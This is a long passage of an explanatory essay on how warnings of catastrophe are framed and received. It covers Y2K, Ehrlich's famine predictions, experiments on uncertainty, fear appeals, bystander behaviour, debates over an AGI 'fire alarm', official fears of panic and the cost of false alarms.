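The Year 2000 problem is the best-known example of the prevention paradox. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or delivery dates. In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager described the danger in *Computerworld* under the headline "Doomsday 2000". By the end of the decade the American government estimated that the country would spend about $100 billion on repairs.

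The Y2K bug caused little disruption on 1 January 2000. Aircraft flew, the lights stayed on, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax. Engineers replied that there was little disruption because they had repaired the systems. The lack of disruption was consistent with both explanations.

Countries that did much less offer a better test. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent relatively little and still had few serious failures. He concluded that much of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, and that organisations could often have waited and repaired whatever broke. The comparison is imperfect because some of these countries relied less on computers, and all of them could use software that American and European companies had already corrected.

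Some failures also showed that the fault was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Martyn Thomas, an engineer who had led repair work for the consulting firm Deloitte, argued years later that his colleagues had found and corrected many serious faults before they could do harm. Quiggin and Thomas can both be right if some of the repairs were essential and many were not.

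De Jager's headline used pure alarm framing, and companies still acted. They had a fixed deadline and a known remedy, and they could check the warning themselves. A bank manager who doubted the consultants could move the clock forward on a test machine and see what happened. Few people warned about asteroids or epidemics can run such a test.

### The Population Bomb

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. He wrote that the battle to feed humanity was already lost and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes. He also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The book sold about two million copies, and Ehrlich became a regular guest on *The Tonight Show*, one of the most popular programmes on American television.

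The forecasts failed. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed large numbers of people in the 1970s, but far fewer than the hundreds of millions predicted. The world's death rate fell, and food production grew faster than the population. Ehrlich had written that he knew of no informed person who expected India to feed itself by 1971. But Indian farmers were already planting new high-yield varieties of wheat, and the wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

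Ehrlich claimed that no programme could prevent the famines, so the prevention paradox doesn't work as a defence of his prediction. It would work for a general warning that food supplies were in danger, because hunger would have been much worse without the new crops. Plant breeders had also begun developing those crops years before he published, so they were not responding to him.

A mistaken warning can do harm if it comes with a harsh remedy. Ehrlich proposed ending food aid to countries that he thought were beyond help, and he wanted the United States to press India to sterilise all men with three or more children. In 1976 the Indian government sterilised more than six million men, many of them under pressure. India had begun its population programme long before Ehrlich's book appeared and had its own political reasons for using force, so he isn't mainly responsible. But when officials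 act on a warning like his, C can include harm as serious as forced sterilisation.

Ehrlich's certainty did more to discredit the book than his extreme language. If he had written in the same anguished style that famine on this scale was possible without better crops, later events would not have proved him wrong. He would also have had a weaker case for abandoning India. In 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich, his wife and uncredited co-author, defended the book for alerting people to population growth, and wrote that perhaps its most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic about the future.

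## Experiments on fear, tone and stated uncertainty

Ehrlich could have kept his anguished language and still admitted that he might be wrong, but readers might have trusted him less for it. We can't tell from the history of his book whether they would have, because everyone read the same text. Researchers can test such questions with framing experiments, in which they randomly assign readers different wordings.

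*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports one such experiment, in which 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read the figure and a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number on a seven-point scale.

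The average trust rating was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence, which therefore lowered trust by about one point. To judge how large a difference is, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Here the standard deviation was about 1.35, which gives an effect size, written d, of 0.75. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the plain figure would trust the number more than a randomly chosen reader of the vague sentence about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. For the range, d was only 0.17, which corresponds to about 55%, and a difference that small could easily have been chance.

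### Ranges, hedges and the limits of prediction

Van der Bles and her team repeated the comparison in three more online experiments, including one about migration, which divides the British public. In the four experiments combined, a range around a central estimate slightly lowered trust in the number (d = −0.15) and made almost no difference to trust in the people who produced it. The explicit verbal hedge lowered trust more, both in the number (d = −0.55) and in the people who produced it (d = −0.21). People who disliked immigration trusted the migration figures less in general, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

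In October 2019, the team also tested a range on the BBC News website, which randomly showed visitors different versions of an article on the British labour market. Of these visitors, 1,531 answered questions about it. Those who read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who read 3.9% alone, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for COVID-19 statistics, from a larger experiment with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but did not reduce trust in its source.

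Readers had some reason to trust a vaguely hedged number less, since they learned that it might be wrong but not by how much. But they don't seem to have considered the size of the uncertainty. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers thought the number about equally uncertain. The researchers suggest that people take a precise range as a sign of competence. In one experiment, though, a range without a central figure, or a figure followed by "±99,000", lowered trust in the number. When the text said only "an estimated 116,000", readers did not notice any uncertainty. An expert who writes of "an estimated 3,000 deaths" has therefore probably not made clear to the public that the number is uncertain.

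People can also react in opposite ways when the average effect is near zero. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes American research on environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The scientists at Pinatubo feared that dwelling on uncertainty would make them look incompetent, and they were right about some of their listeners, but probably not most.

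These experiments concern facts about the present, such as how many people have jobs, whereas a warning concerns the future, where some uncertainty will remain however much data scientists collect. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a prediction of sea-level rise to a national sample of more than a thousand Americans. Adding both a best and a worst case to the central estimate made people trust the scientists more and accept the message more readily, but adding only the worst case did not. The benefit also disappeared when the scientists gave both cases but then said that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to work out the full effects.

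So the public seems to trust a prediction more when its uncertainty is stated as a range with limits. This is a problem for people who warn of catastrophes, because they often can't honestly put a limit on the worst outcome. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range for sea level rise, followed by a much higher figure that it could not rule out. This resembles the kind of admission that cancelled the gain in trust in Howe's experiment. But the admission removed only the extra trust gained from the range, so the experiment is weak evidence for leaving it out. Mileti and Peek's advice to admit doubt about the event but give definite instructions may also help, although none of these experiments tested it.

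### Fear appeals

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for much longer than they have studied stated uncertainty. A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by stressing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. The experiments took place between 1962 and 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). In each, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder one or none, and researchers then measured people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

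On average the frightening messages worked, with a combined effect of d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This means that a randomly chosen person who received the frightening message would be closer to the recommended attitude or behaviour than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time. That advantage is modest, but it could do a lot of good in a health campaign that reaches millions of people.

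In 21 samples that compared moderate and high fear within the same study, the high-fear messages were about as persuasive as the moderate ones (d = −0.05). The confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so the stronger message could still be modestly more or less persuasive. Messages also worked better when they asked for something people could do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for something they had to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). The official's calculation would predict this, because a single action is usually less of a burden.

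The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfires on average across a group of studies. Effects in individual samples, however, ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Much of that spread is noise from small samples, but a particular message could still have done harm.

The debate since then has mostly been about efficacy, the recipient's belief that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out. Tannenbaum and her team found an average effect of 0.43 when the message included a statement of efficacy and 0.21 when it did not. They concluded that such statements help but that frightening messages work without them too.

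Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, disagreed, concluding that the evidence "does not support positive effects of fear appeals". In the theory they favour, a frightened person can reduce either the danger or the fear. People will act if they believe they can escape the danger; otherwise they will look away or decide that the message is exaggerated. Much of the dispute concerned the frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, summarised the critics' argument that no convincing experiment showed that fear changes health behaviour in people who doubt their ability to change, and that smokers doubt their ability to quit.

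*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), an earlier meta-analysis, applied a stricter test than Tannenbaum's. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than intentions. Just six studies qualified. In those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

Supporters of fear appeals replied that the strict test discards most of the evidence. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, argued that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. In a good trial outside the laboratory, Noel Brewer and colleagues (2016) put either picture warnings or the usual text warnings on the cigarette packets of about 2,100 American smokers for four weeks. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group, and slightly more had gone a week without cigarettes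 by the end. The smokers saw the warnings many times and quitting is difficult, so this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear achieves nothing. But it doesn't show what happened to the smokers with the least confidence.

The two sides also measured different things. Tannenbaum's team recorded whether a message contained a statement of efficacy, while Kok's claim is about whether the audience believed it could act. People who already know how to get a vaccination don't need a leaflet to believe that they can. A fairer comparison comes from studies that tested the same threat with and without efficacy information, and Tannenbaum and colleagues list several. In an antismoking experiment by Wong and Cappella, a stronger threat had almost no effect when the message about quitting was weak (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was strong (0.81). Duke and colleagues, however, found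 that a threat worked without such a message (0.41) as well as with one (0.67). Efficacy clearly increases the effect of fear, but whether fear is useless or merely weaker without it seems to vary with the audience and the behaviour.

Another problem for our purposes is that a fear appeal usually changes more than the tone. One experiment in the collection compared two messages about breast cancer. In the more frightening one, women read that many patients die of it, whereas most women with cancer of the uterus recover. In the milder one, they read that doctors can cure some cases if they find them early, whereas lung cancer kills 90% of its patients. All of this could be true, but the first message would make breast cancer seem more deadly. In terms of the letter about the dam, the researchers changed the stated severity as well as the emotion. Even an unemotional reader might respond to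 the greater severity, because it raises L. The average of 0.29 is therefore evidence for telling people clearly how bad a danger is and what they can do about it, which a sober writer can also do. It is much weaker evidence for adding emotive language to facts that people already have.

### Climate messages and belief in a just world

The best-known experimental evidence against alarming messages concerns climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that dire messages threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. Global warming will harm innocent children, which is unjust, so people committed to that belief can protect it by deciding that the warming isn't real.

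In their first experiment, the researchers measured how strongly 97 Berkeley students believed in a just world, then gave them one of two versions of a news article about global warming. *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that one version ended with apocalyptic consequences and the other with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. Among students with a strong belief in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism and the hopeful one reduced it. The Association also reports that Willer thought most people could get past their scepticism if scientists offered solutions in less apocalyptic language.

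The second experiment had only 45 participants, recruited online. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. The task was meant to briefly strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. All of them watched alarming videos about global warming, and those whose belief in a just world had been strengthened were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to change how they lived.

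Neither experiment isolates the effect of alarm. In the first, only one group read about solutions, so the difference could come from efficacy, as Kok's theory would predict. In the second, nobody saw a calm version. The samples were also very small. An experiment that splits 97 people into two groups would detect the average effect of a fear appeal (d = 0.29) only about 30% of the time. Showing that an effect differs between people who believe in a just world and people who don't requires an even larger sample. When an experiment this small does detect an effect, its estimate of the size is often too large.

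Ten years later, Feinberg and Willer were treating the question as unsettled. They joined a replication study, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which began by noting that psychologists still disagreed about whether dire and solvable messages combine to raise or lower belief.

Some evidence in favour of alarm has also come into doubt. Skurka and colleagues reported in 2018 that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and feel more ready to take part in activism. The same group repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2021). Neither effect appeared the second time, according to *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

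### One message, four verdicts

A much larger trial helps explain why researchers reach such different conclusions. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message designed to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a passage of literature instead. Afterwards, everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as a carbon tax, and said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. Finally, they could plant up to eight real trees by searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The task was deliberately dull so that helping would require effort.

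| Outcome | Most effective of the 11 approaches | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in time and place | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | None |

The gloomy message increased willingness to share, which was the largest effect in the trial. It did so even among people who did not believe in climate change. But its readers planted fewer trees than the control group, and it appeared to reduce support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, so measuring only sharing would have made the message look like a clear success when its other effects were negative.

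The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they wanted to finish the survey after several minutes. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other approaches increased planting, though some of the negative effects remained. People may also have felt that planting a few trees was futile after reading how bad things were, but the trial can't separate that from fatigue. The trial also didn't compare a gloomy message with a calm one that gave the same facts, since the control group read nothing about the climate.

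The lower support for policy among doubters matters more for warnings about catastrophes, because doubters are the people who most need persuading. It fits the idea that an alarming tone gives sceptics another reason to distrust the speaker. But average belief was 86%, so most participants already agreed, and the estimates for doubters are based on fewer people and on a statistical model of their prior beliefs.

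In health research too, whether a frightening warning appears to work can depend on which outcome is measured. In 1966 Leventhal and Watts showed visitors to an exhibition films about smoking and lung cancer and invited them to have a chest X-ray on the spot. Smokers who saw the most frightening film were much less likely to have one (d = −1.57). Yet in a questionnaire some months later, they reported more success than the other smokers in cutting down on cigarettes. This may be because an X-ray could bring bad news, whereas smoking less reduced the danger.

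Fear may therefore be most effective at prompting quick, easy, expressive responses, such as sharing an article. Such responses can matter when people have not yet noticed a warning. A campaign that needs people to accept a costly policy has less reason to rely on fear. Experts also have trouble predicting which message will work. In a forecasting study linked to the trial, academics predicted effects on Americans' beliefs better than the general public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting.

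More recent work gives little reason to expect large gains from any wording. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first ran five replication studies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies in one study of 13,544 Americans. Six had statistically significant effects, but with so many participants even a slight change in opinion can reach significance.

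### Whether advocacy costs scientists credibility

Scientists often worry that recommending a policy in a warning will make them look like campaigners, a charge Teller made against Sagan and critics made against Hansen. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Environmental Communication* in 2017. They showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by an invented climate scientist. The post had six versions, ranging from reporting a finding, through urging action in general, to recommending a particular policy.

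Readers found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which is also a policy. Trust in climate scientists as a group stayed the same throughout. Readers seem to have objected more to nuclear power than to a scientist recommending a policy, which resembles the solution aversion that Campbell and Kay found.

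Open support for a politician is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Floyd Zhang later told a random half of about 4,000 Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them asked to see its articles on COVID-19 vaccines when offered. Hearing about the endorsement also lowered their trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

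So an engineer probably loses little credibility by recommending that a reservoir be lowered, unless her audience already dislikes that remedy. In Kotcher's experiment, though, members of the public judged one post by a stranger. Officials who expect every expert to ask for money may be quicker to suspect a motive.

### From volunteers to officials

Most experiments on fear ask people to protect themselves. Of the 248 samples in the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, 202 concerned health. Someone who reads about tetanus can get vaccinated, but can do almost nothing alone about nuclear war or an asteroid. For catastrophes, efficacy has to mean confidence that governments can act and that one's own support would help them do so. It is harder to give people that confidence than to give them the address of a clinic. If Kok is right about what frightened people do when they feel helpless,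 fear should work less well for catastrophes than for diseases. The few relevant experiments, mostly on climate change, are consistent with this but don't establish it.

Researchers also usually show people a message once and measure the response straight away. They measured it on the same day in 194 of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum's team recorded the delay. Warnings about ozone and the climate reached people repeatedly over years, and opponents answered them. Repetition might weaken the effect of an alarming message or make an unfamiliar danger easier to believe, and we can't tell which from a single measurement.

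Stated intentions are also an unreliable guide to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 systematic review, found 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 or later. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people were vaccinated, and it found that a flipchart about tetanus worked equally well with or without the frightening material.

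Very few experiments involve officials. In a study published in 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The legislators' willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or as losses, and the legislators were at least as prone to such errors as ordinary citizens. This suggests experience in office does not protect people from the effects of wording. But the problems were hypothetical, and the legislators did not have to defend their choices afterwards.

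In a study published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues came closer to testing a real decision. They told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade taxpayers to pay, and those mayors' municipalities became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Evidence presented without alarm was enough to change what these governments did. But a reminder letter costs very little, brings in money and exposes a mayor to hardly any blame if it fails, while Armero's officials would have had to evacuate a town.

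## How other people's reactions and past false alarms change the response

In most experiments on wording, each participant reads a message alone and then answers questions about it. People who receive a real warning can usually see what others are doing or ask them, and many remember earlier false alarms. Either could change how they respond to the same words.

### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested how much other people's calm matters. They invited male Columbia University students to an interview and asked them to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room first. Smoke soon started coming through a wall vent. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes, when it was thick enough to make it hard to see.

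Some students sat alone. Others sat with two of the researchers' assistants, who posed as students and went on writing after glancing at the smoke. The rest sat in groups of three real participants.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two calm assistants | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

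A group of three should be more likely than one person to report the smoke. If each student in a group had behaved like the students who sat alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). The samples were small, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One explanation is that people judge a danger partly by how others react to it. Each student saw that nobody else looked worried and concluded that the smoke was probably harmless, without realising that the others were doing the same. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The other explanation is that students suspected a fire but feared looking foolish if they were wrong.

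In interviews afterwards, the students who had stayed said they had decided there was no fire. They had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. These answers favour the first explanation. But nearly all the students also said they had paid little attention to the others in the room, which is hard to believe given the results. A student embarrassed to look frightened might also have persuaded himself that the smoke was steam.

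In another experiment Darley and Latané published in 1968, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students in the second group may have assumed that someone else would help. Calm faces and the fear of being watched don't explain the difference well, because the students couldn't see one another.

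These experiments don't show that crowds are useless in emergencies. Hodder Education's *Bystander intervention* points out that nobody in the early studies was in real danger. Richard Philpot and colleagues examined 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. Skeptoid quotes their conclusion that intervention is "the norm in actual aggressive conflicts" and that someone was more likely to help when more people were present. This can be true even if each person hesitates more in company. If a lone bystander helps half the time, and each member of a crowd of ten independently helps a fifth of the time, the chance that at least one person in the crowd helps is 89%.

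A fight is also easier to recognise than a fire when the only sign is smoke from a vent. Most warnings of catastrophe are more like the smoke, because the evidence is ambiguous and people have time to look around before they decide what it means.

### Whether people need a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the experiment in an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He observes that most fire alarms go off when there is no fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet he thinks people leave more readily when they hear an alarm than when they see smoke, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He argues that no future advance in AI will make worry about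 AGI acceptable in this way, and that people waiting for such a signal should start work now.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, agrees that people often hesitate to act when others are present. But she doubts that fire alarms solve the problem, or that society needs anything like one to respond to a danger. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and participants surrounded by calm actors still stayed. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left quickly when a person in a warden's vest told them to go. She also mentions the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester. Ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving.

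Two films and one disaster can't show how often people ignore alarms, but a more careful trial also found people ignoring them. Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime ran evacuation exercises at an underground station in Newcastle and published the results in 1991. When only a bell rang, most passengers carried on for several minutes. When staff and announcements told them what was happening and where to go, the station emptied in about six minutes.

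Grace thinks alarms help mainly by waking or alerting people who haven't noticed a fire. They can also give a nervous person something to point to besides his own judgement. In her view, concern usually grows by small steps. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another says yes, and someone gets up to look. She cites ozone loss, climate change and the risks of genetic engineering in the 1970s as dangers that people took seriously without a single event making it acceptable to worry.

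The history of CFCs supports Grace, since Americans gave up spray cans years before anyone discovered the ozone hole. However, her examples could only include dangers that somebody had been willing to mention, so they would miss any that people were too embarrassed to raise. On AGI, Yudkowsky has been right that no single test would settle whether it is near. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI systems have passed many of the proposed tests, such as winning at Go, without most people taking this as a sign that AGI was near. But concern can grow gradually without an agreed test, as Grace expects.

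She also questions whether the problem is fear of looking afraid. She thinks she would find it just as hard to leave a room full of people if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. If people mainly dislike standing out, it should help if someone respected goes first, or if officials set a rule in advance, as they did at Pinatubo.

### Checking with others before acting

People rarely act immediately on a first warning. They turn on the television, phone relatives, look out of the window and ask the neighbours what they plan to do. Disaster researchers call this "milling". The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of the research, concludes that it happens whatever the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it. Families also tend to wait until everyone is together, and then need time to pack or find petrol, so a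 delay is not a sign that people have dismissed the warning.

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii mistakenly sent a message to mobile phones saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Mackie's University College London briefing note, *False Alarms and Near Misses*, quotes research which found that people looked for more information and watched what others were doing. Many wanted to check even a warning this alarming.

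The content of a warning can reduce people's need to confirm it. The National Academies list five things people need to know: what the danger is and what it could do, where it will strike, when, what to do about it, and who is giving the warning. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) found that longer phone alerts made people less inclined to search for confirmation than shorter ones did. At the time, American phone alerts were limited to 90 characters, though regulators had decided to raise the limit to 360. *Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues) reports that a large majority of these alerts leave out some of the five kinds of information. The National Academies also report that people are more likely to act when they see or hear of others taking the recommended action.

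Wood and colleagues measured what people said they would do, so their result may not hold in a real emergency. *A Walk in the Park?* describes an experiment with a weather app in a virtual city. Receiving a warning made no difference to whether people intended to look for more information, but those who felt more anxious were more likely to want it. A simulation is weak evidence against decades of research on real disasters, but this one suggests that anxiety may drive some of the search for information. If so, a frightening message that leaves questions unanswered could delay people's response.

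Milling can help or do harm, depending on what other people know. *Modeling protective action decision-making in earthquakes by using explainable machine learning* cites research finding that people in larger groups are less likely to evacuate, which is consistent with the smoke experiment. But neighbours also pass on warnings and offer one another lifts. *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?*, which draws lessons from an asteroid impact exercise, recommends that officials encourage people, especially those who would find it hard to leave, to talk about what they would do.

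Officials can't expect the public to wait while they decide what to say. In the survey reported in *Municipal Risk Communication and Public Trust*, 72.5% of respondents said they would probably ask the emergency services for more information. Only 25.5% said they would wait several hours for instructions from the local authority before doing anything. The rest would presumably rely on what they could find out themselves.

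### Panic and officials' fear of it

Officials sometimes delay or soften a warning because they expect the public to panic. Disaster researchers use "panic" to mean frantic flight in which people stop caring about anyone else. Running from a fire is not panic in this sense, even if the person is terrified. Enrico Quarantelli began studying panic in the 1950s, and he and later researchers found it rare. It is most likely when people think their last way out is closing.

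Eleven people died in a crush outside a rock concert in Cincinnati in 1979, and newspapers described a stampede. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied witnesses' statements to the police and found that many people had tried to help those around them, while those at the back didn't know that anyone was in trouble. John Drury and colleagues collected survivors' accounts of the 2005 bombings on the London Underground and found far more reports of helping than of selfish behaviour. Survivors may prefer to remember their own behaviour as generous, and researchers couldn't collect accounts from people who died. But studies of many other disasters have found the same pattern, so flattering memories probably don't explain all of it.

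Panic is rare, but some people may still behave badly. In the survey of municipal emergencies, 39.5% said they would probably try to get supplies at any cost, even if shops were running out. Officials have good reason to plan for hoarding and blocked roads, and they can do so without hiding the danger.

A fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people in 1977. Before the smoke reached the main showroom, Walter Bailey, a young busboy, walked on stage, took the microphone, pointed out the exits and asked the audience to leave. Many left in an orderly way, but others stayed in their seats, and some thought he was part of the comedy act. His calm warning didn't cause a panic, but the setting and the sight of other people staying seated kept some of the audience from acting on it.

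Officials in the Italian city of L'Aquila went further and offered reassurance. Small earthquakes had shaken the area for months, and a laboratory technician was alarming people by predicting a large one. On 31 March 2009 the national civil protection agency held a meeting of experts in the city. In a phone call recorded by investigators, the head of the agency described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer, wrongly, that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that some victims would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor but had stayed indoors because of what officials had said.

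Scientists couldn't have predicted the earthquake, and most swarms of small tremors end without a large one, so an evacuation would have been hard to justify. But officials could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, and reminded people which buildings were weak. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter. Appeal judges later acquitted the scientists but only reduced De Bernardinis's sentence.

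During the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government held back computer forecasts of where the radioactive plume would travel. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, later said that officials had feared causing a panic. Officials also doubted the forecasts because they didn't know how much radiation the plant was releasing. Meanwhile, some residents of the town of Namie took shelter in a district that lay in the plume's path. In 2020, Donald Trump said he had played down the coronavirus to avoid causing a panic. In a 2008 article, the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that people in charge are themselves prone to panic, and that the measures they take to prevent public panic can be more dangerous than the public's fear.

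### Expert agreement and personal example

A person giving a warning can't control how the neighbours react, but can tell people that other experts agree. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested the effect of such messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries, in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another group also read that 88% of climate scientists agree it is a crisis. A control group read neither statement.

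The message that 97% of scientists agree about climate change corrected people's estimates of that agreement (d = 0.47). It had much less effect on their own beliefs about climate change (d = 0.06 to 0.10). At 0.10, a randomly chosen person who read the message would believe more strongly than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The effect on worry was even smaller, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference to people's own beliefs.

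The message worked better on people who had not heard it before, including people who distrusted climate scientists and people on the political right. Expert agreement may therefore matter more for an unfamiliar danger than for one that most people have made up their minds about. Expert agreement is also only as reliable as the experts' judgement. In 1976 no expert told President Ford that they disagreed with the plan to vaccinate the whole country.

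A speaker can also show conviction by giving up money or comfort because of a danger, since someone who doesn't believe in the danger is less likely to do so. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber studied speakers who don't follow their own advice in a 2016 paper in *Climatic Change*. In two large online surveys, they asked Americans to read about a climate researcher who advised people to save energy, and varied the description of the researcher's own energy use. Participants found researchers with a large carbon footprint much less credible and were less willing to follow their advice.

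Readers may reasonably doubt that a researcher's advice is practical if the researcher doesn't follow it, even though the researcher's own energy use has no bearing on whether the climate is warming. The experiment can't fully separate this doubt from doubt about the danger or from dislike of hypocrites. In a second paper, published in 2019, Attari and her colleagues found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies the researcher recommended, and that researchers who had cut their energy use recovered much of their credibility.

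Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect on what people do in a Connecticut campaign in which volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. The keenest volunteers may have been both more likely to buy panels and better at persuading people. But in follow-up experiments, the researchers randomly varied whether an invented volunteer had panels. Participants responded better to one who did, apparently because they thought he believed in the panels.

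Setting a personal example is easiest when individuals can carry out the remedy themselves. An astronomer worried about an asteroid can't show it by building her own telescope survey, but she can give a weaker signal by changing her research or career, or by risking her reputation. Speakers can also undermine their own warnings without meaning to, as Soares argues about people who sound embarrassed when they mention the danger of AI.

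### Whether false alarms destroy trust

Astronomers withdrew their alert about the asteroid 1997 XF11 within a day, and then worried that false alarms would make people ignore later warnings. Weather forecasters face the same worry far more often, and their records provide the best evidence on whether it is justified.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and calculated each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for differences such as the strength of the tornado, the time of day and how many people lived nearby, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

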